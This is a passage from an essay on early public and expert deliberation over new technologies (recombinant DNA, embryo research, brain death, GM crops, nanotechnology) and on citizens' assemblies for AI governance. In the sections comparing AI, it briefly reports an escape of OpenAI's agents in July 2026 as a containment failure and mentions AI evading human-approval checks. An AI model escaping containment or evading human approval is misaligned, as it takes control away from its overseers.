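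Critics object that too few kinds of people took part. In an article for The Conversation, researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison argue that wider participation would probably have put cost and access on the agenda, and might have made today's gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease affordable. They are right that the agenda was narrow, since the organisers also deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. But the claim about prices is hard to believe, because these treatments cost more than $2 million per patient in the United States as a result of decisions about patents, manufacturing and insurance that other people made decades later.

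Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, are better evidence that narrow participation caused problems. In 1976, Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The city council, which had played no part in the guidelines, halted the riskier work for several months and appointed a board of residents to review it. The board heard both sides and, in January 1977, recommended allowing the research with a few extra precautions. Leaving out the public had only delayed its involvement, although the residents' conclusion was close to the scientists' own.

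The central concept, containment, also had a limit. In *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, an organiser of discussions at a later Asilomar meeting points out that people came to equate containment with safety, which makes little sense for an organism meant for release, such as a genetically modified crop.

### Embryo research and the 14-day limit

The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. Four years later the government appointed a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to advise on what the law should allow. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, used newly released files to reconstruct how the committee dealt with its hardest question, whether scientists could experiment on human embryos. The members spent their entire meeting of 9 November 1983 on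 this question.

Members of the Warnock committee had little hope of agreeing on when an embryo becomes a person. Ferrer Colomer and Pastor (2012), in *The preembryo's short lifetime*, note that the committee left this question open and asked instead how people should treat an embryo. Anne McLaren, the committee's senior biologist, helped it choose a time limit for embryo research. About 15 days after fertilisation, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears where the body's main axis will form. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual.

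The committee's report of July 1984 recommended a limit of 14 days, though seven of the 16 members dissented from the recommendations on embryo research. Warnock later conceded that the exact number was somewhat arbitrary, but she wanted an enforceable limit, and "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge, *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026).

Parliament was at first much more hostile. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned such research, though it never became law. The Scientist's *UK embryo research law is now in embryo* inferred from such votes that four in five members wanted the embryo to have all the rights of a human being. That may overstate the opposition, since more than half the members did not vote on the 1985 bill.

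Two medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority, which began using the word "pre-embryo" for the stage before the primitive streak. The American biologist Clifford Grobstein had coined the word in 1979. Warnock's committee had decided against it because it could imply that the embryo was insignificant or did not yet exist, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*. The Spectator (1986) called the term "thoroughly dishonest" to the extent that its users meant to disguise the continuity of human development from conception. The word also appeared on the consent forms that patients signed before researchers could use their embryos. Lord Kennet asked in Parliament whether the government was content with this, and a minister replied that the wording was up to the authority (Hansard, 1990).

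Under Chalmers's test, both sides would have given up the words "embryo" and "pre-embryo". They could still have agreed on what happens on each day after fertilisation, but they would have disagreed about whether a developing human organism deserves protection from the start. That is a question about values, which renaming the organism could only hide.

Ferrer Colomer and Pastor argue that the new word helped scientists win the vote in Parliament and that they dropped it once they had won. Its rise and decline fit this account, but timing cannot show that the word changed anyone's vote. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 uses the word "embryo" from fertilisation onwards, and the Commons backed embryo research by 364 votes to 193. Researchers and patients had campaigned for five years on the hope of preventing inherited diseases. A few days before the vote, a London team reported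 the first pregnancies from embryos it had tested to avoid such diseases.

Warnock's committee gave both sides a specific proposal to argue about. A speaker in the House of Lords said that the report had "set the parameters for the debate" (Hansard, 1988). But a good proposal was not enough to settle policy. Ferrer Colomer and Pastor recount that an American advisory board had suggested the same 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock. No authority adopted the board's recommendations, and it ceased to exist in 1980. The United States then blocked federal funding for IVF research and left private clinics unregulated.

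The British 14-day limit on growing human embryos has been law for 36 years, and many other countries have adopted it. How long it has lasted is less impressive because for about 26 of those years nobody could have broken it. Embryos survived in the laboratory for five or six days at most, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?*. The limit began to restrict researchers in 2016, when scientists kept some embryos alive for almost two weeks.

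Pressure to change the 14-day limit on embryo research has grown. The British regulator, the HFEA, recommended extending it to 28 days because research beyond 14 days could provide valuable information. Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports the hope that this research would identify early problems in pregnancy and the causes of congenital disease. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, has been reviewing the rule and held a Citizens' Summit with more than 100 participants. The Dutch Senate kept the 14-day limit when it voted by 38 to 35 on 10 November 2026 to let scientists create embryos for research (Infobae, *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos*, 2026).

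Scientists have also reopened the conceptual question by growing embryo models from stem cells, without egg or sperm. British embryo law does not cover these models. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants Parliament to state that they are distinct from embryos. It warns that a legal interpretation treating them as embryos has effectively halted the research in Australia.

### Brain death

Before mechanical ventilators, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then their heart stopped. Ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had failed. Doctors needed to know whether such a patient was dead, especially after the first human heart transplant in December 1967. This is the kind of conceptual muddle that Moor described for computers, since the signs of death had always occurred together and people had never had to choose among them.

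In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School recommended declaring patients dead if they were in an irreversible coma, could not breathe unaided and had no reflexes. Its 13 members were ten doctors, a lawyer, a theologian and a historian. The committee gave practical reasons, including the burden of caring for such patients and disputes over organs for transplant. It said much less about why the loss of the brain should count as the death of a person.

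That argument came later, in 1981, from a commission that advised the US president on medical ethics. It argued that the brain makes the organs work together as one body, so without it there is no longer a living organism. Bernat (2023) explains in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* that the president's commission had already helped to develop a model law in 1980. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for American states to adopt, led that work. Under the model law, which most states adopted, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain".

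The scientific argument has since failed. In December 2013, doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, brain dead after surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law makes an exception for religious objections, and her heart beat for another four and a half years. *The Enigma of Brain Death* explains that the 1980 law rested on the belief that brain death quickly leads to the death of the body, but biological life can continue for years.

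The wording also causes trouble, because some patients meet the medical standard without having lost "all functions of the entire brain". The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, points out that in about half of patients whom doctors diagnose as brain dead, a part of the brain called the hypothalamus still helps control how concentrated their urine is.

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission set up a committee to revise the model law. More than 100 people with relevant expertise took part, according to Scientific American. The Commission's *Determination of Death Act* (2023) offered two versions. One kept the old definition. The other required permanent coma and the permanent loss of both unaided breathing and brainstem reflexes, which is closer to what doctors test at the bedside. It also replaced "irreversible" with "permanent", which covers a stopped heart that doctors could restart but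 will not.

Two Catholic organisations, NCBC and USCCB (2023), objected in a joint submission that the second version would require the death of only part of the brain, not the whole. Participants also disagreed about whether doctors should need a family's consent before turning off a ventilator. Patient advocacy groups wanted this requirement and medical organisations opposed it, according to a survey that NYU Langone describes. In September 2023 the commission stopped the work because it feared that few states would adopt any new version. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), who led the drafting, call the effort "paused" in *By Statute or by Common Law?*, while *The Enigma of Brain Death* describes it as abandoned.

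Doctors and courts have used the 1980 definition of death for more than four decades, even though the reason for it turned out to be wrong. The definition resembled what Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement, because people could accept the rule without sharing a theory of death. When the drafters reopened the rule, they had to discuss those theories and could no longer agree. Early work on a concept can therefore stay in use long after the evidence has stopped supporting it, because nobody can agree on a replacement.

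### Genetically modified crops

The British government organised *GM Nation?*, a public debate about genetically modified (GM) crops, in 2002 and 2003. By then GM ingredients had been in British shops for years, newspapers had campaigned against them, and supermarkets had removed them from their own-brand products. *The origins of the debate* links public distrust partly to BSE, a cattle disease. Ministers had assured people that British beef was safe, but in 1996 they announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal human brain disease.

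According to Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, the debate on GM crops was meant to be deliberative and to tell the government what people thought, particularly at the grass roots. The government promised to take the results into account when deciding whether farmers could grow the crops commercially. People attended hundreds of meetings around the country, and the results suggested that the public was overwhelmingly opposed.

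The official evaluators, who had spent a year watching the organisers plan and run the debate, disagreed. They concluded that it had exaggerated the strength of opposition, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). This was probably because people chose whether to attend, and those who already felt strongly were more likely to come. A representative survey after the debate found 36% opposed to GM, 13% in favour and 39% undecided, according to press reports collected in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. Opponents still outnumbered supporters by almost three to one, but the meetings had not shown how many people were undecided.

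The survey also shows that people's views were mixed. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports interviews with 1,363 people in their homes. While 85% thought too little was known about the long-term health effects, 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries, and 44% saw possible benefits for the environment.

The exercise had some value. Its evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), in *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, treat it as an unprecedented experiment for Britain, and elsewhere Horlick-Jones and colleagues credit it with prompting widespread interest and considered discussion. But it settled no conceptual question. Many opponents objected to the power of large companies over food, including ownership of the seed. The official decision depended instead on the risks of particular crops to health and wildlife, and evidence about those risks could not address the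 objection to corporate power.

In March 2004 the government approved one type of GM maize in principle and opposed the beet and oilseed rape it had tested, mainly because of trials that measured the crops' effects on wildlife. The maize's developer withdrew it within weeks, and British farmers have not grown GM crops commercially. Parliament did not distinguish until 2023, and then only for England, between GM plants whose genetic changes could have arisen through traditional breeding and other GM plants. This distinction might have been useful in 1996, though the gene-editing methods that made it pressing did not yet exist.

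### Nanotechnology

British officials and scientists hoped to avoid a repeat with nanotechnology. In 2003 newspapers were writing about "grey goo", an imagined swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume the planet, and a Canadian campaign group was calling for a moratorium on some research. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the subject. In their survey, only 29% of Britons said they had heard of nanotechnology.

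The two academies published their report in July 2004. They used the plural "nanotechnologies" because the word covers many techniques with little in common except scale. They separated particles fixed inside a product, such as a computer chip, from free particles that people might breathe in, and judged that health concerns should focus mostly on the free ones. They set self-replicating machines aside as too remote to need regulation. They recommended that regulators treat tiny particles of a familiar chemical as a new substance, because a material can behave differently at that scale.

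The academies called for public discussion of nanotechnology while it was still new. Several public discussions followed, including a citizens' jury in the north of England in 2005 and a series of dialogues run by Demos, a think tank that had argued for involving the public earlier in a technology's development. European cosmetics rules later required manufacturers to identify nanomaterials in the ingredients list. Nanotechnology never became as big a political fight in Britain as GM crops did.

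The early work may deserve some of the credit, but the absence of a controversy is weak evidence, because the best-known products were things like sun cream and sports equipment and no accident made the risks vivid. Public exercises can lead to conflict as well as help avoid it. In France, where a national commission held public meetings on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, protesters disrupted several of them and the organisers had to cancel others. Kahan's experiment also showed that balanced information could divide Americans on nanotechnology, so the calm in Britain may have lasted partly because few people were paying attention.

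### What the cases have in common

| Case | How early | Who took part | Conceptual question | Rule | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Before any practical use | About 140 people, mostly biologists | What makes an experiment safe enough? | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Method still in use, requirements relaxed from 1978 |
| Embryo research | After the first IVF birth, but decades before embryos could survive 14 days | A committee of 16, then Parliament | How should people treat an embryo, and until when? | 14-day limit, 1990 | 36 years so far, only about ten of them with any practical effect |
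| Brain death | After ventilators, eight months after the first heart transplant | Mostly doctors, then lawyers and a presidential commission | When is a person dead? | Model law, 1980 | 46 years so far, though its scientific basis has failed |
| GM crops | After years of controversy | Members of the public who chose to attend | None settled | Decisions crop by crop | No lasting settlement |
| Nanotechnology | Before most people had heard of it | Scientists and engineers, then small groups of citizens | Which nanotechnologies raise concerns? | Changes to existing product rules | Still in force, with revisions |

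In the first three cases, people replaced a question they could not answer with one they could. Nobody in 1975 knew whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, but an inspector could check a laboratory's air lock. Warnock's committee recommended a 14-day limit on growing embryos for research, which was easy to check, without saying when a person begins. These cases are some evidence that a small group can usefully make this kind of substitution before a controversy is at its worst. The original questions came up again, though, when scientists wanted to release modified organisms or grow embryos for longer, and when someone had to explain why a warm body with a beating heart was dead.

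This comparison cannot show that early deliberation caused the good results. In 1975, recombinant DNA had a small, cohesive research community and no products, while GM crops were debated late and had large companies with seeds to sell. If GM crops went badly, the reason could be the late debate or the companies' commercial interests, and five cases are too few to tell which. The American embryo board is a more informative case because it holds the idea roughly constant. Its failure suggests that an idea needs an institution that can turn it into a rule.

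Fame also distorts the sample, because historians write more about successes than failures. Suppose 20 professions deliberate early and ten do well. If historians write about eight of the successes but only two of the failures, early deliberation will seem to readers to work 80% of the time when it works half the time.

Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, searched more systematically, starting with 20 leads and finding six cases reasonably similar to AI in which scientists or companies restrained themselves with little government involvement. The two most successful were Asilomar and an effort by the physicist Leo Szilard to keep research on nuclear fission from reaching Germany. Szilard began asking colleagues for secrecy in early 1939, but a leading French team published its results anyway. He succeeded in 1940, after the war had made the danger obvious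 and the National Academy of Sciences had arranged for journals to withhold sensitive papers.

Loke concludes that abstract arguments about distant dangers are unlikely to be enough. Efforts at self-governance did better when something had made the risk seem real, when governments might step in, when the field was small, and when journals, large customers or respected scientists supported them. Nanotechnology companies tried to govern themselves without a salient risk and failed. Support from respected scientists did not have to be unanimous, since James Watson was among those who voted against Asilomar's recommendations.

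He acknowledges that his method was modest. He spent an hour or two reviewing each of the 20 leads and scored them subjectively, and most of the six cases came from biotechnology. He also suggests that people worried about extreme AI risks should connect them to everyday problems such as privacy. His cases do not support this advice very well, because the hazards that prompted physicists and biologists to act were atomic bombs and epidemics, not everyday problems. They support the narrower claim that people act on a danger they find believable. A good argument can still help people understand an event when it happens, as Szilard's did once war broke out.

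### How AI compares

AI now has several of the features on Loke's list. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 made one danger believable, and eminent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio have supported warnings. The field of AI is far too large for the kind of consensus that biologists reached in 1975, but few companies can train the most powerful models. The DNA synthesis industry was similarly concentrated when its members agreed to screen orders for dangerous sequences, with four companies controlling 80% of the market. Large pharmaceutical companies had pressed them to screen orders, and big buyers of AI could press its developers to adopt safeguards.

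AI researchers also resemble the biologists of 1975 in how little they can calculate about the risks of their work. AI Impacts contrasts those biologists with the Manhattan Project physicists, who had enough theory to assess whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. No one has a comparable theory for estimating how likely a future AI system is to escape control.

The largest difference between Asilomar and AI is commercial pressure. Berg and his colleagues gave up some months of research, whereas an AI company that pauses may lose customers and investors to a rival. AI also has no equivalent of the NIH, which could enforce Asilomar's recommendations by withholding grants. AI researchers and others met at Asilomar in 2017 and agreed on a list of principles, but companies that raise their own money could ignore them. The Conversation article criticises that meeting too for admitting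 only experts. Leaving out the public may be harder to defend now, since 65% of American adults in the writers' own 2020 survey wanted a say in how society applies scientific research.

Containment applies to only part of what AI companies do. A closed test environment resembles a secure laboratory, and the July escape was a containment failure in the sense biologists meant. But AI companies build models to release them, as seed companies do with crops, and a model that anyone can download is even harder to recall than a plant. Laboratory rules will not help much with systems that millions of people already use.

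AI's closest equivalent to the 14-day limit is the threshold of 10^26 computing operations in the Californian law. An inspector can check both numbers, and both stand in for something harder to judge. The primitive streak appears at about the same age in every human embryo, so day 14 will still mark the same stage of development in a century. But as methods improve, developers need fewer operations to achieve a given ability, so in a few years a model below the threshold may be able to do what only models above it can do today.

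## What deliberation among citizens achieves

Experts did most of the early conceptual work on recombinant DNA, embryos and brain death. When Britain opened its debate on GM crops to everyone, people who already felt strongly were the most likely to attend. Political scientists have tried to avoid both problems by choosing ordinary people at random, giving them time and information, and recording what they think at the end. The two main formats are the citizens' assembly and the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, developed in the late 1980s.

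### From the draw to the final vote

A deliberative poll starts with a survey of a representative sample. The organisers then invite some of those people to discuss the subject, and ask them the same questions again afterwards. Meta, the owner of Facebook, held one on AI chatbots with Stanford in October 2023. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,000 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. Of these, 3,974 received an invitation and the other 1,502 formed a control group, which was asked only to answer the surveys. In the end, 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 of the control group completed the second survey.

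Participants received background material on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against them, and discussed them in small groups by video over a weekend. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue to speak, prompting people who had said nothing and intervening when someone was rude. Near the end of each discussion, the group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a session for all participants.

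A deliberative poll ends with the second survey, so it produces individual answers but no joint statement. Members of a citizens' assembly learn and discuss in much the same way, but usually for longer, and then write recommendations and vote on them. The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals.

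Conceptual questions can enter through the briefing, because its writers have to choose what the terms mean. Organisers usually ask outsiders to check the briefing. In Meta's forum, an advisory committee vetted it and also supplied many of the experts, so the committee influenced both what participants read and what they heard.

Participants can also raise conceptual questions themselves in the small groups. Meta's forum asked whether chatbots should be "humanlike", and a group could have asked the experts whether that meant fluent speech, displays of emotion or claims to have feelings. John Nelson argues in *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that agreed principles for AI often hide this kind of ambiguity, since people who all endorse fairness may still disagree over whether a hiring or admissions policy is fair. He recommends using deliberative methods alongside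 polls because deliberation gives people time to work out their priorities and reasons.

A deliberative poll is poorly suited to conceptual work because the final survey must repeat the questions from the first so that the answers can be compared. A participant who has come to think that "humanlike" covers two different things cannot say so on the form, and a changed answer may reflect a new understanding of the word rather than a new opinion. Members of an assembly can rewrite the question, so an assembly is better suited to this work, but its effects are harder to measure.

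### Whether opponents move closer

The best-known test of deliberative polling is "America in One Room". In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 voters answered the same surveys without attending.

In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and colleagues reported that Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most, compared with the control group. Before the weekend of deliberation, about four in five of the Republicans thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to enter legally, and afterwards about two in five did. Democrats became less keen on some expensive new programmes, such as a government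 bond for every newborn child. Members of each party also felt more warmly towards the other.

The researchers surveyed both groups again about a year later. Attendees were more engaged in politics than the control group and voted differently in the 2020 election. This is good evidence that the weekend had a lasting effect on engagement, but it doesn't show lasting agreement.

Discussion can also push groups further apart. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, with each group drawn entirely from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. Afterward the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even when members gave their answers privately. The groups had no balanced briefing, no experts and hardly anyone who disagreed. A town that holds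 its own meeting on AI may therefore move further in the direction it already leans, while a national sample that hears competing experts is more likely to move closer together, as the one in Dallas did.

Differences among Fishkin's participants in Dallas shrank, whereas Kahan found that balanced information divided Americans over nanotechnology. Discussion may explain the contrast, since Kahan's participants read alone and Fishkin's also talked to people who disagreed with them. But the two studies also differed in subject, length and setting. A better test would randomly assign some people to read only the briefing and others to read and discuss it.

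A smaller gap between the parties isn't necessarily an improvement, because both could converge on a mistake. Supporters of deliberative polling care more about whether people have considered the other side. Chang and colleagues add that unchanged opinions are informative too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments.

Deliberation may improve participants' judgement, but very few voters take part. Oregon has tried to deal with this since 2010 through its Citizens' Initiative Review, in which about 20 voters chosen by lot spend several days studying a ballot measure. They write a one-page statement of the main facts and arguments, which the state has printed in the official voters' pamphlet. When John Gastil and his colleagues randomly assigned some voters to read such a statement, those voters knew more about the measure than others did. This is some of the best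 evidence that careful work by a few people can improve the judgement of people who took no part. A panel on AI could use its statement to explain what "loss of control" covers.

### What citizens have discussed about AI

Several exercises since 2023 have asked citizens about AI, though not all of them had people deliberate with one another.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | How chatbots should treat users |
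| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot |
| Taiwan's deliberative poll, 2024 | About 450 | AI and the integrity of online information |
| Meta forum, October 2024 | More than 1,000 | How AI agents should deal with users |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | How people should use AI agents |
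| EU citizens' panel, autumn 2026 | About 150 from 27 countries | Democratic resilience, with AI as one topic |

In Meta's 2023 forum, participants became more favourable to AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose in every country, from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points in both countries, which is harder to attribute to sponsorship by an AI company. Participants may simply have become more familiar with chatbots, since the share who had used one rose by 7 to 12 points between the surveys.

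These figures are changes among participants, so they do not show how much of the change the forum caused. The control group helps to estimate that because its members had also wanted to take part. The comparison is imperfect, though, because only 39% of those invited turned up, and they may have differed from those who did not.

The 2025 forum included Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as well as Meta. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to these uses if a person had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Participants also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms rather than guess. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they particularly disliked guesses based on location or language.

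A requirement for human approval helps keep people in control of an AI system, but the organisers presented it as a product feature and did not ask what should happen if a system evaded it. None of the exercises in the table had catastrophic risk as its main subject. Companies that pay for a forum mostly want advice on their products. Governments have been slower to ask about AI at all. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that the founders of a permanent global citizens' assembly chose climate as its first subject. Few citizens chosen by lot have therefore had the chance to deliberate about whether AI could escape human control.

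### One evening at Harvard

A small study from March 2026 did deal with catastrophic risk, though its participants had chosen to attend a public book talk at Harvard University. They answered the same questions before and after the event (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments and common questions to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

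About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if nobody outside the AI companies did much to restrain them. People chose one of seven probability ranges. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints and report a rise from 50% to 70%.

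That makes the change look larger than it was, because a few people moving from one range to another can shift a median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Another 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Chose a higher range | Chose a lower range | Mean change in points |
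|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject. People rated their own knowledge, and only after the event. The groups started with similar estimates, so the differences between them appeared during the evening. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but these numbers are too small to show a pattern.

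The share of participants who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among people who had known only a little. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

These people had come to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their mean estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, which did not assume that companies would go largely unimpeded. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a typical citizen would react. They can still show how this audience changed, although the 89 may not include people who left early or lost interest.

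The event also had only one guest, Soares, who was arguing his own case. He wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky and is one of the study's two authors. Kestin raised objections, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing, but his role was to question Soares, not to defend the opposite view. A deliberative poll would have paired Soares with an expert who doubted the danger.

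The lack of a control group matters less here than it would over a year, because the news can hardly have changed people's minds in an hour. Something about the evening almost certainly did, but it could have been the arguments, the speaker's manner, or a wish to give the answer that seemed expected. A second audience, drawn at random from the same ticket-holders, could have heard a sceptic. If newcomers there had lowered their estimates by 12 points, the obvious conclusion would be that newcomers move towards the view of whoever speaks to them.

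Kestin and Soares think people were genuinely updating their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. The correlation was fairly weak (0.29), and a persuasive but mistaken speaker could also produce it. In Chong and Druckman's experiments, people who weighed an argument as they read it were more likely to keep their first opinion after hearing the other side. So newcomers who left the talk more certain could be harder to correct if Soares is wrong.

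The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, as the AI Impacts survey did. Someone who learned from the talk how much "disempowerment" might cover could therefore give a higher figure without changing their mind about any particular event. The study shows that opinions changed and confidence rose. To show that judgement improved, researchers would also need to test whether people knew more facts, could state the best argument against their own view, or gave consistent answers when asked about each outcome separately.

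### Proposals from 2026

The idea of letting citizens chosen by lot govern AI became prominent soon after ChatGPT did. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and two colleagues argued for it in June 2023 in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). In September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help slow the AI race in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026).

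Landemore and Tang base their argument on a game called the stag hunt. Hunters can share a stag if they all keep to their posts, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Suppose a country gains 4 if it and its rival both slow down, 3 if it races, and 0 if it slows down while the rival races. Slowing down is then the better choice if the country thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to slow down too. Landemore and Tang conclude that countries need assurance more than coercion. Outside evaluators could verify what companies are doing, and a witness that every side trusts could vouch for it. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds would not reassure a rival government.

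If a country could gain 5 by racing while its rival slowed down, it would do better to race regardless of what the rival did, and no witness could change that. The proposal therefore depends on whether leaders believe a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead. President Trump's remarks about falling behind China suggest some leaders do not. Governments might also distrust an assembly whose members include a rival's citizens, especially if those citizens could be punished at home for what they said.

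A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had set out a broader plan in three tiers. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should and should never do, which could produce a draft set of principles within months. People would then discuss the draft together online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, preferably convened by the United Nations, that could amend or replace the draft. Nobody could enforce the final text in court, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

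A coalition called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to attach citizen deliberation to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead a session there, complained beforehand in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that governments were acting without shared measurements or standards, which she compared to regulating road safety without agreeing on what a car is. The coalition published a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting and sent the UN recommendations for the next one. In September it was still developing its method, holding workshops in San Francisco, Washington and online to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

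Tang's case for such proposals draws on Taiwan's experience. From 2014, officials and volunteers used a process called vTaiwan to discuss new rules for technology, including rules for Uber after it arrived. Participants could vote on short statements online and add their own, but they could not reply to one another, so they had little reason to quarrel. Software grouped people by how they voted and picked out the statements that all the groups supported.

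By Tang's account, advertisements for investment frauds were using faked videos of celebrities in early 2024. The government texted 200,000 random telephone numbers, and about 450 volunteers, chosen to reflect the population, deliberated online in groups of about ten. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* includes this deliberative poll. Participants supported requiring platforms to verify who was behind an advertisement and holding them liable for losses if they didn't. Parliament passed a law with similar rules that summer.

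Like Warnock's committee, Taiwan's citizens replaced a hard question with one that an official can check. Nobody has to judge whether a video is deceptive if the law instead requires an identifiable person to sign for it. But fraud was a favourable subject because it has victims and nobody defends it. Tang was also a minister responsible for the process, so an independent account of how much it changed the law would be more convincing.

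### Cost, speed, capture and influence

Cost is the weakest objection to a national assembly. The French convention cost more than €5 million, or over €33,000 a member. That is a lot for a town, but only a few per cent of what American campaigns spent on advertisements about data centres in the 2026 general election. Meeting online saves travel costs, and Stanford's software removes the need for paid moderators.

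Speed is a more serious problem. The French convention took nine months and the EU panel three, whereas OpenAI had to contain its agents within days. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests dividing the work. Experts would diagnose incidents, which takes specialised and sometimes dangerous knowledge. Citizens would decide in advance how much risk to accept and what officials may do in an emergency, and would judge afterwards whether officials had kept within those limits. An assembly could then settle early what counts as a loss of control, and officials could apply that definition during an incident.

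Landemore proposes to address the problem of speed by beginning with chatbots. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week. But people who talk only to a chatbot never have to answer another citizen, so this first tier is closer to a large survey than to deliberation.

It would also increase the danger of capture, in which organisers steer the result. Landemore admits that the companies would control the models that summarise everyone's views. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the countries. To counter this, she proposes that several models argue and leave a record of their disagreements, and that people check and correct the draft in the later tiers.

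Interested parties can capture a deliberation before anyone speaks, by influencing the choice of questions and briefings. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. It would select three "constitutions", documents setting out how AI models should behave, and companies would have to adopt one to win federal contracts. Experts from government and industry would write the material for the council's three-month training, so companies that wanted the contracts could help teach the people setting the conditions. The 2025 forum had a better safeguard, since academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted its briefing. Such vetting could make the answers fairer, but it would not by itself add a missing question to the agenda.

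The evidence is stronger for the last objection, that these forums have little influence. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which helped run Meta's forums, says such events are feasible and produce actionable recommendations, but companies may not act on them. A spokesperson told Democracy Technologies that Meta's commitment was "very real" but that the company was still working out how best to use the results. In its account of the 2025 forum, Meta does not name a decision that the forum changed. Landemore, who advised a 2023 OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public input, thinks it achieved far less than the company's reach allowed. Anthropic trained a test model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and the model's answers were less biased in some areas. But a small internal team, with some outside experts, wrote the constitution that the company published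 in January 2026.

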